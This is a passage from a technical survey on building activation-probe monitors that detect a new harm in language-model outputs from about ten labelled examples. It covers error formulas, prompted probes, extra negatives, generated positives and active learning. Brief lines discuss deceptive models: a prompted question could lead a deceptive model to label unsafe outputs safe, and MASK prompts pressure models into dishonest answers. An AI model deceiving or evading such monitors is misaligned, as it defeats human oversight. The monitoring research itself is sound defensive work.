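These results don't show that ten positives would be enough, because 200 labels for about 1,280 activations (the average for these models) is a far easier problem than the running example. A separation of about 4.3 would produce the mean-difference classifier's AUROC even with equal noise in 1,280 directions. The learning curve is more encouraging, because this classifier stopped improving at about 50 examples per class when Llorente-Saguer varied the training set from 10 to 100 per class. With equal noise and a separation of 4.3, going from 50 to 100 should have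 raised the AUROC from about 0.94 to 0.975. The early plateau suggests that the effective dimension is well below the number of activations.

The fitted direction was also about 82° from the noisiest direction in the harmless prompts. A developer might remove the noisiest direction to lower the effective dimension, and this would have shortened the difference between the class averages by only about 1%.

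The direction depended heavily on how the activations of different tokens were combined. One method, max-pooling, takes the highest value of each activation over all the tokens of the prompt. The other uses only the last token, which comes after the instruction. In the four instruction-trained models, the two methods gave directions about 73° apart on average (a cosine of 0.29). Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to the pooling method and does not identify the feature that the model uses.

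If both directions were exact and the noise were equal in every direction, swapping one for the other would lower the AUROC from 0.99 to about 0.75. The actual loss was much smaller, with the max-pooling direction reaching 0.98 on last-token activations and the last-token direction reaching 0.94 on max-pooled ones. The noise may be lower along the borrowed direction, or errors in estimating both directions may have made them look further apart than they are. Either way, the angle between two fitted directions is a poor guide to whether one can replace the other, so it is better to test this on labelled examples.

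Llorente-Saguer also removed the mean-difference direction from the activations and fitted a new one. With max-pooling, the AUROC fell to an average of 0.60, which Llorente-Saguer interprets as evidence that the signal is concentrated in one direction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing that direction makes the two training averages identical. The second fit then has no difference in means to learn from, even if the true means still differ in other directions.

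A direction can also become less accurate when the model changes. In three of the families, a direction fitted to the base model lost at most 0.010 in AUROC when applied to the instruction-trained version. In Gemma-3, the AUROC fell by 0.057, to 0.922, and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives was 0.175, compared with 0.751 for a direction fitted to the instruction-trained model. A developer who borrows a direction from an earlier version of a model should therefore refit it using the new version's activations on the older harm's examples.

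### Prompting the model with a question about the harm

If the developer can describe the new harm in words, the language model can supply a direction more specific to that harm. Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested this with GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. In their method, prompted probing, the developer adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and instructs the model to answer "Yes" or "No". A logistic regression then classifies the activations at the last token, just before the model answers. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question causes the model to gather the relevant information at that token.

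Even without labels, the question provides a detector. A passage's score is the model's raw score for "Yes" as the next token minus its raw score for "No". This difference is a fixed weighted sum of the model's final normalised activations, so the weights give a rough direction in the sense used above, which labels can then improve.

Tillman and Mossing compared four main approaches: the model's own answer, a prompted probe, an ordinary probe on the last token, and a probe on SAE features. Their tasks were detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions, and telling positive from negative film reviews. For each of the SAE's features, of which there were about 512,000, they took the highest value over all the tokens, then kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the classes.

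The prompted probe generally performed best for a given number of labels, and its advantage over the ordinary probe was largest when labels were few. With plenty of labels, the SAE probe did about as well as the prompted probe. The model's own answer was a strong baseline, but all the probes could beat it with enough training data, by a wide margin on false answers. SAEs did better here than in the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. Combining SAE features with the question brought little further improvement.

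The prompted probe also worked fairly well when the test data differed from the training data. Tillman and Mossing trained probes for harassment and violence on English text and tested them on other languages. They also trained probes on single messages and tested them on conversations. For a given performance on familiar data, the prompted probe did at least as well as the ordinary probe on unfamiliar data in all four comparisons, while the SAE probe did worse than the ordinary probe in two.

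The disadvantage is that the model needs extra compute to process the passage again with the question attached. Placing the question at the end reduces this, since one pass over the passage can then be reused for questions about many harms. Another risk applies to detectors of scheming. Tillman and Mossing warn that the question itself could prompt a deceptive model to label unsafe outputs as safe. An ordinary probe avoids this risk because it only uses activations that the model has already computed.

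### Adapting an existing detector

A developer may already have a detector for a broader or older category. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect interactions that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes used 8,192 activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, and all their initial training examples were synthetic. On six outside datasets, the best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected only 43% of positives, and the best language-model classifier detected 55%.

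McKenzie and colleagues then continued training the probes on labelled examples from the data the probes would be used on. As few as 32 examples, half of them positive, improved the average AUROC. Probes trained first on the synthetic data did better than probes trained only on the new examples. The advantage was very large when there were few new examples, and smaller but still present with 256.

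If the noise is equal in all 8,192 directions, the separation is 4 and the borrowed direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the best one, 32 labels, half of them positive, would lower the error only from 15.9% to 15.5%. A clear improvement from so few labels suggests that the correction lies in relatively few directions, or that the noise is far from equal. The developer in the running example has only ten positives rather than 16, but could use thousands of negatives.

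In *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) adapted a text classifier to new safety rules by borrowing examples from old ones. They started with a 62-billion-parameter language model that they had fine-tuned on four safety rules. They then gave it five randomly chosen examples for a fifth rule, along with the 100 examples from the old rules that were most similar to those five. They used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only about 50,000 numbers added to its input.

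They repeated this with each of five categories of toxic comment as the new rule. The classifier's AUROC was 0.69 to 0.78 without any examples of the new rule, 0.74 to 0.82 after prompt tuning on the five examples alone, and 0.86 to 0.92 when the 100 similar examples were added. The last range covers all five categories and the better two of the three similarity measures. Fine-tuning all 62 billion parameters on the same 105 examples gave a lower AUROC, 0.81 to 0.84.

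The added examples had to be similar to the new ones. On a second task, judging whether actions are morally acceptable, adding 100 random examples from the old rules to the five new ones barely raised the F1 score (a combination of precision and the true-positive rate), while adding similar examples raised it substantially.

### When the new harm is unlike the old ones

A borrowed direction fails if the new harm doesn't differ from harmless text along it. The cosine c is then zero and, under equal noise, the error is Q(0), or 50%. The same happens with a borrowed subspace perpendicular to the line joining the means. More labels don't help as long as the detector uses only that subspace.

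None of these studies tests a completely new kind of harm. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, like AdvBench, contain explicit harmful requests, and Llorente-Saguer did not test disguised requests, long conversations or other languages. Tillman and Mossing varied the language and format but kept the harm the same. Balashankar and colleagues held out whole categories, but the categories overlapped (the labels for "toxic" and "obscene", for example, had a correlation of 0.68). They also report gains for rules with a low correlation to the others, which is the most relevant evidence here, though all the comments came from the same source.

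A broad category may cover more new harms than a narrow one. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probe on two datasets that they had not used during development. It beat nearly all the language-model classifiers on a set of harmful prompts in several languages, but did worse than nearly all of them on a dataset about mental health. They could not explain the second result. They also caution that monitors may miss some harms if developers overlook a relevant concept when deciding what to monitor.

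Ten positives are still enough to check a borrowed direction, since their average along it is accurate to about a third of a noise standard deviation. If the true separation along the direction is 2 noise standard deviations, the ten positives will usually average between 1.4 and 2.6 above the negatives. If the direction does not separate the harmful outputs from the rest, the difference will usually be between −0.6 and 0.6.

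This check becomes less reliable when the developer tries many directions and keeps the best. Among 100 unrelated directions that all miss the harm, the best would show a separation of about 0.8 by chance. The check is also misleading if reviewers found the ten positives with a detector for an older harm. Those outputs would score high along the old direction because they were selected that way, and the sample would exclude harmful outputs that the old detector missed. Positives from user reports or randomly reviewed traffic are better.

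## Adding harmless, unlabelled and generated examples

A developer with ten harmful examples can easily add more harmless outputs, unlabelled outputs from live traffic, and harmful examples written by a language model. Extra harmless outputs are the easiest to analyse, because the error formula gives a limit on how much they can help.

### How much extra negatives are worth

With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the noise in the two averages that a mean-difference classifier compares has covariance Σ/n₊ and Σ/n₋. Different examples go into each average, so the noise in their difference has covariance

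Σ(1/n₊ + 1/n₋).

If each class has n/2 examples, this equals 4Σ/n. The error formula for balanced classes therefore also works for unequal ones if n stands for

4 / (1/n₊ + 1/n₋).

Wang and Jiang (2017) proved in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* that the class sizes affect the error through the same sum if the developer corrects the threshold for unequal class sizes.

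With five positives and five negatives, n is 10. As the number of negatives grows, 1/n₋ goes to zero and n approaches 4 × 5 = 20. Adding unlimited negatives therefore helps as much as increasing both classes to ten examples. The table gives the predicted errors for five positives at a separation of 4.

| Negatives | n in the formula | Error, D = 4,096 | Error, D = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 42% | 9% |
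| 20 | 16 | 40% | 7% |
| 50 | 18 | 40% | 6% |
| 1,750 | 19.9 | 39% | 6% |
| Unlimited | 20 | 39% | 6% |

Epidemiologists face the same limit when they compare people who have a disease (cases) with people who do not (controls). A study with J controls per case is 2J/(J + 1) times as efficient as one with a single control per case. This factor is 1.6 for four controls and never exceeds 2, so a common rule of thumb is to stop at four. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023), in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case*, showed that four is too few for studies that test millions of genetic variants, each at a very strict significance threshold. In one of their examples, going from four controls per case to 50 raised the chance of detecting a real association from 65% to 84%. A developer who screens thousands of features for a few useful ones has little reason to stop at four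 negatives per positive, because this screening also needs a strict threshold and negatives take almost no effort to obtain.

The number of positives also limits the accuracy of logistic regression. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves that when positives are rare, the variance of the fitted weights is inversely proportional to the number of positives, not the total number of examples. A developer can discard most of the negatives without losing accuracy in the limit, as long as the remaining negatives far outnumber the positives. Duplicating positives at random to balance the classes can make the estimates worse. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the variance result to nonlinear models. These theorems assume a fixed number of features and a growing number of positives, so they do not cover the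 case of ten positives and 4,096 activations.

A developer could also train on harmless examples alone and flag whatever looks unusual. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) compared 14 detectors on simulated machine faults. With fewer than 20 faulty examples, the best detectors were ones that don't use labels and instead flag points far from their neighbours. Detectors that use labels improved greatly at around 30 to 50 faulty examples, while extra healthy examples mostly made no significant difference.

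But the simulated data had only two or ten features, and this approach gets much worse as features are added. Suppose a detector scores outputs by their distance from the average negative, the noise is equal in every direction, and the class means are 4 standard deviations apart. Its AUROC is about 0.95 with ten features but 0.55 with 4,096, because the random variation in the other directions is much larger than the difference between the classes. With 4,096 features, a mean-difference classifier trained on ten positives and plenty of negatives reaches 0.71.

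### Negatives for the threshold and the covariance

The usual threshold for a mean-difference classifier works badly when the classes are unequal in size. The classifier normally flags an output if it is closer to the average positive than to the average negative. But an average of only five positives retains much of their individual noise, so it is far from everything else, including new positives. With 4,096 equally noisy activations, the squared distance from a new positive to this average is about 4,096 × 1.2 = 4,915. Its squared distance to an average of 1,750 negatives is only about 4,114, even with a separation of 4. The classifier would therefore miss almost every positive.

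*New Hard-thresholding Rules based on Data Splitting in High-dimensional Imbalanced Classification* (Mojiri, Khalili and Hamadani, 2021) proves that a detector using Fisher's rule with a known covariance can end up flagging almost nothing. This happens when negatives increasingly outnumber positives, the number of features grows faster than the number of positives, and the separation between the classes does not grow too quickly. The error on positives then approaches 100% and the error on negatives approaches zero, so the average over the two classes approaches 50%.

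The developer can fix this using negatives alone, by scoring a few thousand that were not used in training and setting the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. Wang and Jiang instead calculate the bias and subtract it. With equal noise of variance 1, this means adding ½(d/n₊ − d/n₋) to every score, or about 408 in the example. Neither method changes the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays at about 0.65.

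The other use of negatives is to estimate the noise covariance, and here more than a few thousand can help. Wang and Jiang worked out how using an estimated covariance affects the error of Fisher's rule when there are more examples than features. The estimate multiplies the number inside Q in the error formula by √(1 − d/n), where n is now the total number of examples. With 4,096 features, ten positives and 5,000 negatives, this factor is 0.43. At a separation of 4 and with equal noise, Fisher's rule then has an error of 43%, compared with 35% for the mean-difference classifier. With 50,000 negatives, the factor is 0.96 and the two rules differ by less than one percentage point. A developer who wants to use the full covariance should therefore collect at least ten times as many negatives as there are features.

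### Spam and honesty probes with one to ten positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested how much adding negative examples helps on real activations. The tasks were to detect spam in Enron emails, using activations from Gemma-2-9b, and to detect dishonesty in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using the MASK benchmark. MASK uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then prompts that pressure it to say something false. The probes used the activations from the model's dishonest answers. For both tasks, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples where the model appeared to know the correct answer, because they wanted to detect dishonesty rather than ignorance.

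They tested 13 probe designs. Linear probes, probes on 1,024 selected SAE features and probes based on cosine similarity each came in four versions. These versions combined the tokens' activations by averaging them, taking the maximum, using only the last token or computing a weighted sum. The thirteenth design was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. When training the linear and SAE probes, they gave the few positives more weight so that the negatives would not dominate.

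They trained each probe on a few positives and either an equal number of negatives or all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). They repeated this with ten random splits and tested on balanced sets. The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC. The text messages are a separate spam collection, on which they tested the probes trained on email.

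| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron email | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK honesty | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | 1 to 10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages | 50 to 150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

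The gains with one to ten positives are about what the error formula predicts for doubling n. For example, with a separation of 4 and an effective dimension of 300, unlimited negatives would raise the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07 over this range, and by less than 0.01 with 50 or more positives. On the spam task with 150 positives, the extra negatives would still almost double n, but the direction is already accurate enough that this would hardly raise the AUROC.

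If the effective dimension were 4,096 at the same separation, the gain would peak at about 0.07, with around 50 positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim found almost no gain there, which suggests that the noise in these activations is concentrated in far fewer directions, or that the classes are very well separated. The comparison is rough because none of their probes was a plain mean-difference classifier.

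The results on text messages are a reason for caution. All the extra negatives were emails, so the probes may have learned how spam differs from ordinary email, and spam doesn't differ from ordinary text messages in quite the same ways. A developer should take negatives from the traffic that the detector will screen, including every format and language in that traffic.

### Positives written by a language model

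Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried to add positives by having GPT-4o-mini write more spam. They gave it the one to ten real positives and any emails it had already written, and asked for up to five new emails at a time that differed in structure from all the others. A program rejected batches that contained exact duplicates.

For the five probes with the highest AUROC, doubling the set in this way worked best. It raised their AUROC by an average of 0.026 and their true-positive rate at 1% false positives by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Averaged over all 13 designs, tripling the set worked best. Expanding it tenfold or twentyfold hurt performance, especially with very few real examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes had begun to fit the language model's style.

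This explanation is plausible because, if generated emails differ consistently from real spam, they shift the average of the positive examples by that difference multiplied by the generated share. The share is half when the set doubles, 90% when it grows tenfold and 95% when it grows twentyfold. Meanwhile, each further batch removes less of the random noise. The cosine-similarity probes, which depend directly on the class averages, got much worse with heavy expansion, while the SAE probes kept improving even at twentyfold.

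Generated examples can add information only if the language model that writes them has already learned something about the harm. GPT-4o-mini was presumably trained on a great deal of spam, so its emails could include kinds of spam missing from the ten originals. Its training data may contain much less about a new kind of misuse. Tyagi and Heimersheim reviewed some of the generated spam and found that some examples were very similar to one another. They also point out that if a misaligned model were the only one able to produce examples of its own misbehaviour, people could not easily check how good or varied those examples were.

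### Why larger models needed fewer positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion parameters upwards. Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples. This trend was clearest with one to ten positives, but it had exceptions. On text messages, for instance, some smaller models did better than larger ones.

This result is consistent with the theorem of Rohban and colleagues, even though larger models usually have more activations per layer. The theorem is not a reason to prefer probes on small models, because it holds the separation fixed as features are added, while a larger model may separate spam from ordinary email more clearly. With few labels, a model with four times as many equally noisy activations needs a separation only 1.41 times as large to get the same error. The effective dimension may also grow more slowly than the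 number of activations.

Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and that detecting it does not guarantee success on new and complex forms of misalignment. They tested one layer per model and only two main tasks. Their approach also assumes that a model that deliberately deceives people represents this consistently in its activations, an assumption researchers dispute.

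### Unlabelled traffic

A developer can use unlabelled outputs as negatives without reviewing them. If one output in a thousand is harmful, 5,000 unlabelled outputs contain about five positives. Including these five moves the average negative a thousandth of the way towards the average positive, which hardly affects the direction. They matter more when setting a strict threshold, since a good detector would give them some of the highest scores. Reviewing the few dozen highest-scoring outputs by hand solves this problem and may turn up new positives.

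Unlabelled data could in principle do more than this. If the noise were equal in every direction, we could find the line joining the means by looking for the direction of greatest variance in a large unlabelled collection, and a few labels would show which end is harmful. In *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023) asked whether combining labelled and unlabelled data (semi-supervised learning) can outperform both this two-step method and using the labels alone. They assumed balanced classes and equal noise.

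Let s be half the separation, n_l the number of labelled outputs and n_u the number of unlabelled ones. For a given s, the excess error is the amount by which a detector's error exceeds the Bayes error. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Țifrea and colleagues compare three rates:

- with labels alone, the excess error is proportional to d/(s·n_l)
- with the two-step method, it is proportional to d/(s³·n_u), given enough labels to tell which end is harmful
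- with the best possible combination, it is proportional to d/(s·n_l + s³·n_u).

The last denominator is the sum of the other two, so it is at most twice the larger one. Combining the two kinds of data can therefore improve on the better separate method by at most a constant factor. Țifrea and colleagues found that a weighted average of the two classifiers could still beat both in experiments on simulated data and ten real datasets. The gains on simulated data were largest when neither kind of data was clearly more informative.

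Unlabelled data is unlikely to be far better than ten labels when harmful outputs are rare, although this theorem doesn't rule it out. Suppose that the class means are 4 apart and the noise has a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 directions. If half the outputs are harmful, the difference between the classes adds a variance of 4 along the line joining the means. By a standard result on high-dimensional covariance matrices, the top principal direction then begins to align with that line at about 256 unlabelled outputs. If only one output in a thousand is harmful, the added variance is 0.016 and the number of outputs needed rises to about 16 million. Even then, the method works only if no other direction has unusually high variance. In real activations, the variance from differences in topic or language would easily exceed 0.016.

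### Combining labels and unlabelled data under sparsity

The comparison changes when only a few features differ between the classes, because the developer can then use labelled and unlabelled data for different purposes. Azar and Nadler proved this for a four-step method that requires knowing roughly how many features, k, differ.

1. For each feature, compute the difference between the average labelled positive and the average labelled negative. Keep the features with the largest differences, many more than k but far fewer than d.
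2. Compute the covariance of the unlabelled outputs on those features and find its top principal direction.
3. Keep the k features with the largest weights in that direction, and find the top principal direction again using only those.
4. Use the labels to decide which end of the direction is harmful.

The labels may be too few to identify the useful features but still enough to rule out most of the useless ones. The unlabelled data can then be used to find the useful features among those that remain. Azar and Nadler identified a range of sample sizes where their method approaches the Bayes error in the limit, although no classifier using only the labelled examples could do better than chance. In this range, the unlabelled data alone contains enough information, but no efficient algorithm could extract it if a widely used conjecture about computational difficulty is true.

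One simulation had 100,000 features, 100 of them useful, and a separation of about 3.5. According to the paper's supervised boundary, selecting features from labels alone would take about 460 labels. With 200 labels and enough unlabelled data, the paper's method came close to the Bayes error of 4.2%, while methods that used only labelled or only unlabelled data had much higher errors.

However, Azar and Nadler assume that half of the unlabelled outputs are positives. Reducing 4,096 features to 400 would lower the requirement in the earlier calculation about tenfold, but a harm that occurs once in a thousand outputs would still require about 1.6 million unlabelled outputs. The method is more practical if the developer can first gather a collection in which harmful outputs are more common. If 10% of the collection were harmful, the top direction would start to become informative at about 200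 outputs, and a good estimate would take several times as many. But it would be simpler to have people label that many outputs.

### Choosing which outputs to label next

Even a weak first detector can make labelling much more efficient. If one output in a thousand is harmful, reviewers who label 1,000 random outputs will find about one positive. Suppose they instead label 1,000 outputs flagged by a detector with a 1% false-positive rate. With ten training positives, a separation of 4 and an effective dimension of 50, the detector catches 88% of positives, so reviewers would find about 80. With an effective dimension of 4,096, it catches only 6%, but reviewers would still find about six. The developer can then retrain the detector and repeat, a process known as active learning.

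The detector may keep finding only the kind of harm it was first trained on. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, measured this with social media comments, 1.3% of which were hate speech against a religious group. They started with 50 positives, all directed at Muslims, and 50 negatives. In each of ten rounds, they chose 100 more comments to label and then retrained a text classifier. After the last round, they measured how much hate speech against other religions the classifier caught, averaged over 25 runs.

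A common strategy is to label the examples about which the classifier is least certain, those with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. The resulting classifier caught only 2% of hate speech against other religions, compared with 17% when random comments were labelled. The first classifier had classified hate speech against other groups as harmless with high confidence, so selecting uncertain examples seldom picked it out. The best strategy, discriminative active learning, produced a classifier that caught 55%. It trains a second classifier to distinguish labelled from unlabelled comments, then selects the comments that look least like those already labelled. Of the 101 positives it found on average, 94 targeted other religions.

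The bias does not always matter. Silcock and Löwe ran a similar test on news articles, starting with positive examples about world affairs and measuring how many sports articles the classifier caught. It caught between 86% and 91% of them with every active learning strategy, compared with 56% with random labelling. Sports articles are easy to recognise once a few have been labelled. The hate-speech task was much harder, and no strategy achieved precision above 20%.

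Discriminative active learning may be less productive for rarer harms, because most outputs that look unfamiliar will be harmless. A developer could spend part of the labelling budget on high-scoring outputs, to collect positives quickly, and the rest on outputs unlike any already labelled. Overall performance is a poor measure of whether this works. In the hate-speech test, one strategy's F1 score was not significantly below the best, yet its classifier caught only 10% of hate speech against other religions. Silcock and Löwe could see this because they knew which group each comment targeted, but a developer facing a new harm usually won't know which kinds of harmful output are missing from the first ten positives.

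## Where the two-Gaussian model misdescribes text and activations

The ten positives may all show one kind of harm while the traffic contains several. The two-Gaussian model cannot represent this because it gives the positives a single mean. It also assumes that each class is Gaussian, that both classes have the same covariance, that the training examples are independent, and that live traffic follows the same distributions as the training data. Real activations violate all these assumptions to some degree. Some violations make few-label detection easier than the error formula predicts, others make it harder, and a few make a poor detector look excellent in tests.

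### Gaussian shape

Few activations follow an exact bell curve, and SAE features, which are zero on most inputs, are not even close. This often matters little to a linear detector, because its score adds up thousands of activations. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small, independent contributions is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of each one. Under suitable conditions, a classifier's error therefore approaches what it would be on Gaussian data with the same class means and covariances. Statisticians call this Gaussian universality. (It needs the noise to be spread over many directions, which the outlier dimensions described earlier can prevent.)

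Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, worked out when universality fails. They model each example as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own random factor. A few informative factors have different averages in the two classes, and the rest are noise. Mai and Liao proved that the classifier's error matches the Gaussian prediction only if the informative factors are Gaussian within each class. The noise factors can have almost any distribution, because there are so many that their total is Gaussian anyway. But the informative factors are few and each has a large weight, so their distributions affect the shape of the score's distribution.

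The shape of an informative factor's distribution can make detection easier than the two-Gaussian model predicts. Suppose the factor averages 1.5 for positives and −1.5 for negatives, with noise of either +1 or −1. Positives then have a value of 0.5 or 2.5 and negatives a value of −0.5 or −2.5, so a threshold of 0 makes no errors. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would give a separation of 3 and an error rate of 7%.

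It can also make detection harder, especially at low false-positive rates. Suppose a detector has a separation of 4, and 2% of the negatives are harmless outputs on the same subject as the harm, with scores centred on the average positive score. To keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the developer has to raise the threshold to that average, so that only half of this group exceeds it. The detector then catches 50% of positives instead of 95%. Modelling all the negatives as a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance would give a predicted detection rate of about 90%. The AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.988.

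*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem of this kind in probes for chemical and biological weapons. Harmless expert text contains the same technical terms as harmful requests, so a few high-scoring terms could cause a false alarm. The paper's modified training bases each decision on the average of the eight highest-scoring stretches of text and penalises isolated score spikes in harmless exchanges. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this raised the true-positive rate by about 36% compared with earlier probes of the same type.

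The developer can look for such a group in a histogram of scores for negatives held out of training. If the scores were Gaussian, about 7 out of 5,000 would be more than three standard deviations above the average. If there are 50, the developer should read those outputs to find out what they have in common. The same check won't work for the positives, because ten are too few to show the shape of their distribution.

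### The choice of loss

Non-Gaussian factors also affect which loss, the measure of misfit that training minimises, works best. The square loss is the squared gap between the score and the label (+1 or −1), while logistic regression uses the logistic loss. Mai and Liao proved that a classifier trained with the square loss uses non-Gaussian data just as it would use Gaussian data with the same means and covariances. It cannot exploit anything else about the shape of the informative factors, whereas a classifier trained with the logistic loss can.

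In a simulation with 800 examples and 200 features, the logistic loss gave higher accuracy than the square loss when one informative factor took only two values within each class, even with the best regularisation (penalty on large weights) for each loss. It had no advantage when that factor was Gaussian. Mai and Liao found the same pattern in pictures of clothing, using 512 training images. The logistic loss did better on a pair of categories with clearly non-Gaussian factors, but not on a pair whose factors were nearly Gaussian.

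These results assume that the number of examples is comparable to the number of features, so they don't settle which loss to use with ten positives. With so few labels, a developer usually needs strong regularisation, which makes the choice of loss matter less. This is because the weights shrink towards zero as the penalty grows, and each training example's influence comes to depend only on its label. With balanced classes, both losses then produce the mean-difference classifier.

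### Equal covariance

If positives vary more than negatives, the average of ten positives is noisier and the mean-difference classifier gets worse. But the difference in variation can also be used to detect positives. Suppose that positives have 5% more noise variance than negatives in each of 4,096 directions, and that the means are 4 standard deviations of the negatives' noise apart. A detector that scores outputs by their distance from the average negative is almost useless when the covariances are equal, but here its error would be about 12%, compared with about 35% for a mean-difference classifier trained on ten positives.

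This works only because thousands of small differences in variance add up. If the noise were confined to 50 directions, a 5% difference would be too small to notice. The developer can check by measuring each example's squared distance from the average negative, then comparing the mean for the ten positives with the mean for held-out negatives.

A difference in variance may have nothing to do with harm, though. Averages over fewer tokens are usually noisier, so if the ten harmful outputs happen to be short, their averaged activations will vary more. The detector would then be measuring length and would fail on long harmful outputs.

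### Several kinds of harm

Suppose a harm comes in six equally common kinds. The average of each kind is 4 noise standard deviations from the average negative, and the six directions from the average negative to these averages are perpendicular. If we knew the direction for one kind exactly, a detector using it would have an error of 2.3% when tested on that kind and on negatives.

The mean-difference classifier averages all the positives together, so it scores outputs along the diagonal between the six directions. Along this diagonal, each kind is only 4/√6 = 1.6 standard deviations from the negatives. For K perpendicular kinds with a separation of Δ each, the error is

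Q(Δ / (2√K)),

which is 21% for six kinds. More labels give a more accurate estimate of the diagonal, but they can't reduce the error below this level. Fisher's rule uses the same diagonal here, so it does no better. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would catch 24% of positives, compared with 95% for a detector aimed at a single kind.

The developer could instead train one detector per kind and flag an output if any of them gives a high score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses a similar rule, with 16 probes on the same layer. Each extra detector adds false alarms, so the thresholds have to be higher than for a single detector. Each detector also learns from only a share of the positives. The table gives approximate errors for an effective dimension of 50, with thousands of negatives and equal numbers of positives of each kind.

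| Positives | One mean-difference classifier | Six classifiers, one per kind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 31% | 20% |
| 60 | 24% | 9% |
| 600 | 21% | 5% |
| Unlimited | 21% | 5% |

Splitting the positives helps even with only two of each kind, if reviewers can sort them correctly. But with 12 positives in 4,096 equally noisy directions, both methods would have an error of 47% or 48%.

The table also assumes that the developer has examples of every kind. If ten positives are a random sample from six equally common kinds, there is a 73% chance that at least one kind is missing. If the kinds' directions are perpendicular, a detector would flag outputs of a missing kind no more often than it flags negatives.

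Real kinds of harm may have more in common than this. If the directions of every pair of kinds had a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0, a single mean-difference classifier with unlimited labels would have an error of 6%. How much having several kinds raises the error therefore depends on how much they have in common, which has to be measured.

### How far examples of one kind cover another

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured this for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply would harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The study used 14 evaluation sets, each representing one kind of conversation. Four sets covered each of the first two concepts, and six covered instruction-following, with kinds such as refusing a harmless request or contradicting a supplied document.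 Language models generated the training conversations, and Checkervarty trained each probe on 10 to 590 of them, half positive and half negative. The main probe used one layer of Gemma-3-27B-IT.

To compare learning speeds, Checkervarty fitted a curve to AUROC against training set size and found the number of samples that gave half of the total improvement. A further test used training sets containing only the kind under evaluation, all kinds mixed, or all kinds except that one. The table shows medians for generated samples, with results for real samples in brackets.

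| Concept | Samples of the same kind for half the gain | Samples of mixed kinds for half the gain | Share of the mixed set's gain without the kind under evaluation | AUROC on the other kinds after training on one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 (12) | 8 (16) | 95% (95%) | 0.98 (0.87) |
| Harmful reply | 7 (9) | 18 (20) | 90% (76%) | 0.86 (0.75) |
| Follows instruction | 11 (17) | 117 (75) | 67% (51%) | 0.80 (0.59) |

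A single kind was about equally easy to learn under all three concepts. Half of the samples were negatives, so 7 to 11 generated samples contain only about four to six positives. The concepts differed mainly in how well one kind substituted for another. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap between instruction-following and the other two concepts to this difference on generated samples, and 66% on real ones.

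The results for a single kind are encouraging for a developer with ten positives. If the separation within one kind is 4, reaching half the gain with ten balanced samples corresponds to an effective dimension of roughly 700 in the error formula, well below the number of activations in the layer. But half the gain does not make a detector usable, and the study reports AUROC, not the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. For the generated samples, Checkervarty also decided when to stop training using another 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations, which a developer with ten positives would not have. The tests on real samples used generated conversations to decide when to stop.

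As with the harmful-intent directions described earlier, the angle between two directions was a poor guide to whether one could replace the other. For all three concepts, the lines joining the class averages for different kinds were close to perpendicular, but a direction from one kind still classified generated samples of other kinds with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.95. A small cosine can be enough when the classes are far apart. For example, if the separation is 10 and the cosine is 0.2, the separation along the other kind's direction is still 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

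Checkervarty gives a rough rule for planning how many examples to generate. If T is the AUROC on other kinds after training on one, and K is the number of kinds, a mixed training set needs about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many samples as a single kind. For six kinds and a T of 0.6, this factor is 5. The rule was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 evaluation sets with real samples, and for 8 of 13 with generated ones.

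To apply the same idea to ten real positives, the developer can group them by kind, train on all but one kind and score the positives left out. If those score no higher than ordinary negatives, the detector will probably miss other unfamiliar kinds too. Leaving out single examples is a much weaker test, because other examples of the same kind remain in the training set.

### Examples that are not independent

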